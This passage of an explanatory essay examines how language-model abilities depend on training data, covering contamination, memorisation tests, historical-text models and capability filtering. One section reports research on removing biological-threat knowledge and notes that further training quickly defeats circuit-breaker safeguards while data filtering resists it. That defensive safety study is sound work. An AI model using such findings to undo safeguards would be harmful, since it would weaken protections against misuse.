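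### Correcting a score for questions the model has seen

Suppose a model scores 74% on a test, and its developer discovers that 30% of the questions were in the training data. The model gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy $u$ on the unseen questions must then satisfy

$$0.30\times95+0.70\,u=74,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{74-28.5}{0.70}=65.$$

The model's real score is 65% only if the seen questions are about as hard as the others. If they are much harder, and the model would have got only 45% of them right without having seen them, its score on the whole test would have been 0.30 × 45 + 0.70 × 65 = 59%. If they are so easy that it would have got 95% of them right anyway, contamination made no difference and the real score is 74%.

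Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, use the Hubble models to study how to correct test scores for contamination. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of which had been in the training data of one model in a pair. The other model had seen none of the questions, so its score was the one a correction should recover. Removing the seen questions worked well when contamination was random, but when the seen questions were the hard ones, it left an easier test and made the corrected score too high.

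A better method is to keep every question but replace suspect answers with estimates. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the training data contained question $i$, and let $p_i$ be the estimated probability that the model would have got it right without seeing it. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[c_i\,p_i+(1-c_i)\,y_i\bigr].$$

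The main difficulty is estimating $c_i$. The usual detectors rely on how confidently a model predicts the text of a question. Wei and colleagues found that these detectors were nearly perfect for questions with 64 or more copies in the training data. For questions with a single copy, they scored about 0.53 to 0.56 on one large benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that developers insert a few test questions a known number of times to calibrate a detector. Ten questions can be enough, but only the developer can insert them, and only before or during training.

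### Training on questions that resemble the test

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for long strings of words shared by a test question and a training document. This misses rewritten questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data, which is public, contains a program that does the same thing with different code.

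Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for duplicates of benchmark problems. They used one language model to find similar texts and another to judge which of those were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the sampled problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard methods for removing contamination would have caught very few of these duplicates, and the best single method would have removed only 6.5% of those for CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

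The researchers then measured the effect of such duplicates. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see how far any improvement spread. Before this training, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on MuSR, a benchmark whose questions take several steps of reasoning about a story, and 46.4% on MBPP.

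| Further training | Half it trained on | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies from MuSR | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% before, 27.7% after |
| Rewritten MuSR questions | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% before, 29.8% after |
| Exact copies from MBPP | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% before, 49.2% after |
| Rewritten MBPP questions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% before, 67.0% after |

Training on exact copies of MBPP questions helped a great deal with those questions and hardly at all with the others, as people usually expect from contamination. Training on half of MuSR helped equally with the other half, so the model had not just memorised answers, but it did no better on a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model became good at one benchmark's kind of question without becoming better at reasoning in general. The related benchmark is weak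 evidence that general reasoning did not improve, because Olmo 3 scored barely above the 24% expected from guessing and the benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP questions raised the score on a separate programming test by nearly 12 points, which looks more like learning to program.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 of them replaced by rewritten MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the uncontaminated ones on the half of MuSR with no duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap arose because the uncontaminated model got worse after the fifth pass. Each MuSR question had only four near copies, in line with the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP, but the copies made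 up a high share of the training data, at one example in twenty.

The 65% in the worked example may therefore be too high as a measure of general reasoning, because training on the seen questions could have helped with the unseen ones. Wei and colleagues choose to count this help as generalisation rather than correct for it. That seems right if the ability in question is solving puzzles of this kind, but the score is misleading as a predictor of how well the model will reason about a legal dispute.

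### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Most companies do not publish their training data, but for some subjects we can make a good guess about what was in it. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked language models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of these positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For another third, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position, and the researchers discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the rest, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

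A chess engine measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table shows two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| | Common positions | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
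| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

A model may play worse in strange positions simply because they are harder. The illegal moves are better evidence of memorisation, as Pleiss and colleagues argue, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who had fully learned how a bishop moves should be able to move it legally in an unfamiliar position.

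Even so, finding a legal move can be harder in a random position. The player may be in check, for example, which makes most moves illegal. The researchers did not match the positions for the number of legal moves, and they had no human players for comparison. They also counted an answer as illegal if their program could not read it, which happened with 14.4% of Claude's answers. This probably inflates Claude's figures, though the overall pattern was the same when they read the moves in another notation.

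The results depend a lot on how much the model reasons before answering. With moderate rather than minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 65% to 299 in the random positions and by 77% to 12 in the common ones. Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning works mainly as an amplifier of memorisation, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement in unfamiliar positions. But in absolute terms, reasoning helped most in the random positions, where there was least to remember. The experiment suggests that models rely on familiar patterns when they have to answer quickly, and that they can partly make up for missing patterns by working things out. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and the other models were tested at their lowest reasoning settings, so the error rates may be a poor guide to what current models can do with time to think.

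### Changing the question slightly

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used a version of the perturbation test on eight open coding models and 19 benchmarks. They expected small changes to a question to make a model fail if it had memorised the answer, but to have less effect if it understood the problem. For each problem, they made increasingly altered versions by rephrasing the instructions or renaming the variables in the code. They collected three answers to each version and took the largest fall in performance between one version and the next as a sign of memorisation.

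Most models scored below 0.4 on most coding benchmarks. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on one of them, APPS, far higher than the other models. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which seems to support the method, but it also included another of the benchmarks, CodeContest, where StarCoder's score did not stand out.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. Many researchers suspect that two popular benchmarks, Defects4J and CVEFixes, are in the training data of most coding models. Djiré and colleagues found low scores on both, below 0.1 for CVEFixes, and suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from them. They also mention that a model may instead tolerate small changes to an item because it has seen it many times, without understanding it. A model that gets every version of a problem wrong will also show no fall in performance.

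A model can score highly despite a weak grasp of a subject, even if it has never seen the question. Soft contamination makes scores harder still to interpret, because a model that trained on several rewordings of a problem may well solve another. Changing the question can expose a model that has memorised the exact text, but it can't show that the model has seen nothing similar.

### Two ways to answer in one network

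Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that a model in training can switch back and forth between recalling and working things out, whereas these tests treat it as doing one or the other. They used Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose developers have published the weights from many points in pre-training.

In one test, the prompt contained film reviews with reversed labels, with praise marked "negative" and complaints "positive". The model then had to label a new review. It would call a favourable review "negative" if it worked out the rule from the examples, or "positive" if it relied on the association it had memorised between praise and that word. In another test, the prompt contained sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The model would answer 4 if it continued the sequence, or 8 if it did the subtraction.

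On the test with sums, the larger Olmo 3 model (32 billion parameters) scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were steady over the same period. One more training step changed the answers very little, so the swings were not just noise from the last few steps. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shortcuts compete for space in the network, and that the data from each stretch of training may decide which wins.

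Only the test with reversed labels directly concerns memory of the training data, because continuing 1, 2, 3 with 4 means copying a pattern from the prompt. But both tests matter for crediting an ability. The middle copy of Olmo 3 could plausibly still subtract, but the misleading prompt stopped it from doing so, as bad lighting hampers the vase expert. A less plausible reading is that Olmo 3 lost the ability and soon regained it. Harding and Sharadin's view allows this reading because they identify a model with its weights, which strictly makes each saved copy a different model.

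The larger Olmo 3 model also resisted the shortcuts more often than the version with 7 billion parameters. Sobotka and colleagues found the opposite with their invented creatures, so larger models do not always memorise more and generalise less. One difference is that Sobotka and colleagues added the same small set of new facts to every model, whereas the tests by Wen and colleagues used methods, such as subtraction, that a model could have learned from trillions of tokens.

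### Tracing an answer back to documents

A search for duplicates looks for texts that resemble a test question. Influence functions instead estimate how much each training document affected a model's output, whether or not the two look alike. This effect is close to what counterfactual memorisation measures. Zhang and colleagues define the influence of a document $x$ on another text $x'$ as the average score on $x'$ of models that trained on $x$, minus the average score of models that did not. In their experiments, most new articles depended very little on any single training document. When one document did have a strong influence, it was usually a near copy of the new article.

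Nobody can train hundreds of versions of a large model to measure this directly. An influence function instead uses one trained model and some calculus. It estimates how the weights would have changed if document $x$ had counted slightly more in training, and how that change would have affected the model's error $L$ on $x'$:

$$I(x,x')=-\nabla L(x')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the error on a text changes when each weight changes slightly. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A negative result means that more emphasis on $x$ would have reduced the error on $x'$, so the document helped. For large models, $H$ is far too big to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

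In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two Cohere models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The most influential documents often contained the answer when a model answered a factual question, but usually not when it solved a simple mathematical problem. Many of the documents that influenced the mathematical answers showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind. This suggested that the models recalled facts from particular texts but learned mathematical procedures from many examples.

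These findings are only as good as the influence estimates, and the best way to check an estimate is to remove the documents and retrain. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MathaMAGICal* for a newer method, which tracks each piece of text's effect through successive training updates. They trained small models from scratch on data that was half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. They then tested the models on 200 problems of the missing kind, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The larger of the two main models, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200.

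Over the smaller model's whole training run, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing text was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99. But even there, the rankings of individual pieces of text from two training runs were almost unrelated if the runs differed in their random starting point or another setting.

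It may therefore be meaningless to ask which document gave a model an ability, even if the model clearly learned it from documents. Lee and colleagues got much more stable results for whole categories of text. When they removed the worked examples from the later part of training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Removing simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 reduced the number to 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of the drop may have come from losing the format rather than the arithmetic.

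These findings mean we should be wary of lists of the specific documents behind an answer, unless someone has checked the method by retraining. They don't refute Ruis and colleagues, who used a different method on much larger models and whose main conclusion was about kinds of document, where Lee and colleagues did find stable patterns.

### Credit for recalled answers and for learned methods

The case for crediting the people who wrote the training text is strongest when a right answer depends on one text or its copies. Whoever wrote the solutions to the MBPP problems deserves most of the credit for what Olmo 3 gained from exact copies of those problems, much as the stranger in Chicago deserves the credit for Morris's directions. The case is weaker for the arithmetic in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The worked examples were essential, but none of them showed an addition followed by a multiplication,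 so nobody who wrote them had solved a problem of that kind for the model.

People who credit the model judge it by its performance on unseen items, and they can cite the same 200 problems. They still have to say how far the ability extends. A MuSR score is much better evidence that a model can solve MuSR questions than that it can reason. The chess results need similar care, because a model that plays well from common openings may still apply the rules unreliably in other positions, at least when it answers without much reasoning.

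The chess study also gives some support for crediting the model together with its scaffold. Pleiss and colleagues included Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, and it made no illegal moves. But the program around that network considers only legal moves, so the network never has to get the rules right by itself. A scaffold could do the same for a language model by listing the legal moves in the prompt, which the researchers propose as a further experiment. The combined system would then follow the rules even in positions no one had ever seen, though the model's own grasp of them might remain patchy.

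A scaffold can also raise a score the way memorisation does, because a system with a search tool may find a published solution that was never in its model's training data. Anyone who tests such a system on public questions has to check what it looked up as well as what the model trained on.

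## What happens to abilities when the training data is changed

Taking one text out of a large corpus rarely changes what a model can do, because other texts usually cover the same ground. Researchers can learn more by changing a whole category of text, as Lee and colleagues did when they removed the worked examples from their artificial arithmetic data. If two models differ only in their training corpora, any difference between their scores must come from the corpora or from chance. This is the most direct test of whether an ability depends on data, because nobody has to guess how the model would perform without the text. It is expensive because each comparison requires training a model from scratch.

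### A model that stops at 1930

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of compute, but on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

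The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, partly because some questions were about things that nobody knew in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

The similar scores are more informative than the gap. The two corpora cannot have shared many documents, yet they produced similar skill with language and numbers. Almost any large body of English prose seems to contain what a network needs to learn these skills. Semantic duplicates like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data also cannot explain talkie's scores, because talkie's training text was written before the benchmarks.

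Later models of this kind have mostly been smaller. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a model trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, which should allow comparisons between models that differ by only a few years of text. Levine and colleagues planned a model roughly at GPT-3's level for the summer of 2026. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

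### What else differs between old text and new

talkie's corpus differs from its twin's in more than age. Everything in it had to be transcribed from paper, and the software that did this makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With ordinary machine transcription, a model achieved only 30% of the performance of one that trained on human transcriptions with the same computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's remaining deficit may therefore come from bad scans, and some from the mix of subjects that people wrote about before 1931.

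The tests also favour modern text. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of several continuations of an everyday scene. They kept only questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of these in the style of the 1800s. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

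| Model | Original questions | Timeless topics only | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie (to 1930) | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (to 1913) | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (to 1900) | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but changing the style made a large one. GPT-2 XL and talkie were almost level on the original questions, but talkie was 11 points ahead on the rewritten ones. The rewriting may have made some questions harder or easier, and a modern model's imitation of old prose differs from real old prose. Even so, modern models lost up to 12 points while the historical models gained or held steady, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Comparing GPT-2 XL and talkie on only one version would lead to the wrong conclusion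 about how much common sense each had learned.

*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that the scoring method can have an even larger effect. When the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, talkie's base version did best in every category. Some modern models scored below chance on questions with long answers because they assigned higher probabilities to modern wording than to authentic wording. When the models wrote their own answers, the order reversed. On knowledge questions, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. This shows that a model can know a great deal about a period without having learned to write like it. It does not show that web text is better for learning history, because Gemini is a much more advanced model.

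### Text from after the cutoff

A corpus of old text is a clean test only if it contains no later text, which is difficult to achieve. Archives file some documents under the wrong date, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove such material, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The full version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

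One way to check a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues use the number of bits per byte,

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2\times(\text{length of the text in bytes})},$$

where $p(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the description. A higher number means that the model finds the text harder to predict. For the historical models, the average rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it was roughly flat from 1700 to the present. The cutoffs are therefore real, but an average over many events can hide a few leaks.

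To look for leaks directly, Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain 1,744 events and say when they happened. talkie's chat version got both the explanation and the year right for none of the 1,025 events after 1930. Ignoring the year, it explained about 0.9% of them correctly. These figures probably understate the leakage. The same model fully identified only 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff, although its corpus must have covered many of the others, so the test will also miss most of what leaked.

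Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913. The archive had dated later volumes by the year each journal started. A few misdated volumes can hardly explain why talkie is as good with numbers as its twin. They would matter much more if someone claimed that a historical model had invented something, since a single leaked article could contain the idea.

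### Learning to program without having read any code

Neither Python nor digital computers existed in 1930, so researchers can use talkie to test whether a model can learn programming from a few examples. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and modern models the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, along with several other functions as examples. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct.

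This is a generous measure. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt solves the problem at least once in 100 with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{100},$$

which is already 63% when $p$ is 1%. The models trained on old text still did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

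Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It could also be a lucky edit, given the number of attempts. Harding and Sharadin's proposed perturbation test would help distinguish the two. If the model understood what decoding requires, it should also reverse a function that multiplied or swapped letters, and should leave the sign unchanged when asked to encode twice.

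Talkie programs much better when it is trained on more than a handful of examples. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer who goes by ricdomolm describes training it further on 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair. It then fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, or 4.48%. The modern twin fixed about 26, or 5.75%, after the same training. Individual runs varied by several bugs, so much of the difference could be luck.

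Both scores are very low, and the gap might be larger between models that program better. But the twin was pre-trained on web pages that included code, and this seems to have given it little lasting advantage. talkie clearly had to be trained on programs before it could write useful ones, but not necessarily during pre-training. Edwardian novels and patent applications were apparently almost as good a foundation for learning to program as the web.

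### Removing one subject

Replacing a whole corpus changes many things at once. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) kept most of the corpus the same and removed only documents related to biological threats. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to make models with public weights safer, since anyone can train such a model further.

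The filter began with a list of technical terms. In the stricter version, the researchers deleted every document containing at least two of them, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents for the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

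O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They trained the unfiltered model until it got 50% of a standard multiple-choice set right. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete a sentence without seeing a list of options. Filtering had a weaker effect when the models could see the options, and it did not lower their scores on tests unrelated to biology. Interfering with the networks' internal activity also raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

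Further training is a good way to find out whether a model lacks knowledge or only fails to show it. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text containing nothing about biological threats soon made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo other safeguards.

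Harding and Sharadin hold that if an ability returns after a little further training, the original model probably had it. By that standard, circuit breaking hid the knowledge and filtering kept the models from acquiring it. But the difference is one of degree. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment, and that 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the public test they used, along with its accompanying texts, cost more than $200,000.

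The filtered models could still use the missing information when they were given it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract, which the models could learn from many other subjects.

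### Finer filters, and behaviour that is harder to remove

Deleting a whole document because it contains two technical terms also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. They found that this reduced medical ability as much as deleting documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

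Filters also miss some documents, and a large model may learn a good deal from those few. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore try to control where in the network the knowledge goes. During training, text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject can adjust only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. Knowledge from unlabelled text on the subject tends to end up in the same weights. When some of the labels were wrong, this method removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less harm to other knowledge than filtering did. The experiments used small models, so it is unclear how neatly knowledge would separate in a large one.

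Both methods work best when the ability depends on text that is easy to recognise. Hacking is harder to isolate because so much of it is ordinary programming. Tendencies may also be harder to filter out than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts because only a small part of the corpus contains them, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from a corpus does not reliably prevent a model from producing such text later.

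### Working out what was removed

A model might also infer missing information from the text that remains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about the distance between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No statement named the city, but the models could afterwards identify it as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models worked out that a coin was biased from the results of individual flips, or described a function after training only on examples of its inputs and outputs. Such inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

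Only one large city is the right distance from all the others, so the distances left little doubt about the answer. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested a harder kind of gap in the training data. They trained small models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, leaving out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The digit 0 still appeared at the end of 10 and 20. Some of the models had first trained on web text with arithmetic and mathematical symbols removed. The test problems included 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

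When the researchers withheld examples with zero from the training data, none of the models could add with zero, whether or not they had also trained on text. Tens or hundreds of examples with zero were enough for a substantial improvement, and models that had trained on text needed about half as many. The models had no trouble when a different digit was withheld. A missing 5 presumably fits the pattern of its neighbours, while zero is the only digit that leaves a number unchanged when added to it.

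These models had at most 124 million parameters and had to answer immediately, so the result is weak evidence of what a large model could work out with time to reason. It does suggest that counting the documents a filter removes may be a poor way to evaluate it. A model can still infer a fact after every mention of it is deleted if the remaining text implies it, while a much smaller deletion can remove information that the model cannot infer from the rest.

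How the remaining facts are distributed may matter as well. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines "monofacts", which occur exactly once in the training data. Statisticians have long used observations of this kind to estimate how much is still unseen. If $N_1$ of a birdwatcher's $N$ sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is roughly

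$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Researchers had already used monofacts, which are facts that appear only once in the training data, to study why language models make up facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* extends this work to true statements that a model has never seen. The researchers trained models on datasets with different proportions of monofacts, then tested whether they could produce exact results published after the models' cutoff dates. In two families of models, a higher proportion of monofacts led to more discoveries. Training on many monofacts may teach a model that there are other facts it hasn't seen, which would encourage both correct and false guesses. If so, even a model's ability to produce facts that aren't in its training data depends partly on that data.

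Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving such a model only the observations available at the time and the requirement that its theory be consistent. A project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted a version of the test. Luo and colleagues warn that the test requires a corpus with no leaks of later knowledge, which nobody has yet shown how to build at the necessary scale. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might be too small and because nearly all the physicists who had read the same papers as Einstein failed too.

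### Needing the data and owing the ability to it

These experiments show which abilities need which data, but they do not show that an ability belongs to that data, any more than a student's Russian belongs to her teacher. A better way to judge how much credit particular authors deserve is to consider how easily other data could replace their writing. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked facts that a few specialists had discovered and written down, and the rest of the training text did not make up for the loss. If an unfiltered model reproduces one of those facts, the specialists deserve most of the credit. In contrast, talkie and its twin learned to handle language and numbers about equally well from the writings of almost entirely different people, so no author in either corpus can claim that the skill depended on her. At most, the credit goes to people who write English in general,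 which is a much weaker claim than crediting job applicants with a cover letter the model writes.

The comparison also raises a problem for Betker's view that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves. If very different datasets can lead to the same skill, a model's dataset does not fully explain why it has that skill. Betker would still be right to predict that talkie and its twin know different things.

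A model needs its training corpus only while it learns, and its developer could then delete every copy without changing the model's answers. In the open-book test, however, the filtered models could answer only while the abstract was in the prompt, so the model and the document can answer the question together but the model alone cannot. The same is true of a filtered model with a search tool. Removing a subject from the training data therefore changes what the model knows but does not determine what the whole system can do.

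## Whether learning from human text limits a model to human skill

If a model's skills depend on what people have written, it seems natural to conclude that the model can't become more skilled than those people. An apprentice who only ever copied a carpenter would presumably end up no better than the carpenter. For language models, the argument for an imitation ceiling has four premises:

1. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so the best it can do is give each continuation the probability that people give it.
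2. When the model writes, it picks continuations with those probabilities, so it is right as often as the people it learned from are on average.
3. The average of a group is never better than its best member.
4. Post-training can make a model use its skills more consistently, but it cannot give the model new ones.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that the argument works for pre-training in an idealised case. Suppose that $k$ people answer the same kinds of question and contribute equally to the training text, and that person $i$ has an average score of $R_i$. A model that imitates the group perfectly then scores

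$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\le\max_i R_i.$$

Making the model larger or giving it more text cannot change this, because the proof already assumes perfect imitation. But the proof also assumes that the model picks words with exactly the probabilities it has learned, and a model can be run in other ways.

### Averaging out mistakes

People often make different mistakes but agree when they are right. Suppose that in a certain chess position, every player in the training data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator that samples normally also finds the best move 40% of the time. Halving the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of the best move becomes

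$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times0.1^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.22}\approx73\%.$$

Near a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely move, which here is always the best one. This has the same effect as letting the players vote.

A vote does not help if the players share a mistake. Suppose they still find the best move 40% of the time, but fall for the same trap 50% of the time and play each of the other five moves 2% of the time. The trap is now the most likely move, so it tends to win the vote.

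| How the model picks its move | Best move, varied mistakes | Best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Samples normally | 40% | 40% |
| Squares the probabilities | 73% | 39% |
| Always picks the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with small models that learned chess from transcripts of games on the website Lichess. The models never saw a board and were not given the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a level of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play above that level.

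The researchers suggest that the stronger players' choices were too alike for a vote to correct much. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. The benefit was also much smaller than in the idealised example. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that a strong chess engine rated best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

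In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a far larger effect when they made the mistakes independent. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the experts' writing got more than 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, such models were about as accurate as a single expert. Real mistakes are rarely this independent, because people pick up the same myths and learn from the same textbooks.

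Averaging also becomes harder as tasks get longer. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse an expert who slips with probability $\eta$ at each step. If $\eta$ is 5%, the expert gets through 10 steps without a slip 60% of the time, but through 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. A learner will therefore see very few examples of what to do late in a flawless solution. The researchers prove that to match the expert's performance without slips, a learner with a fixed set of examples may need a number that grows with the length $H$ of the task roughly as

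$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\eta}\right)^{H}.$$

The growth is far slower if the learner can attempt the task itself and ask the same error-prone expert what to do at each point it reaches. In one experiment, models learned to add 31 numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, from a teacher with a 20% error rate. Models that got feedback on their own attempts did much better than those that only copied the teacher.

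This result describes the worst case, and a network that recognises similar situations may need far fewer examples. It is still a reason to think finished texts are a poor source of skill at long tasks, since nobody can ask the writers about the model's attempts.

### Pooling what different people know

The proof of the ceiling assumes that everyone answers the same questions, but people tend to write about what they know. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.

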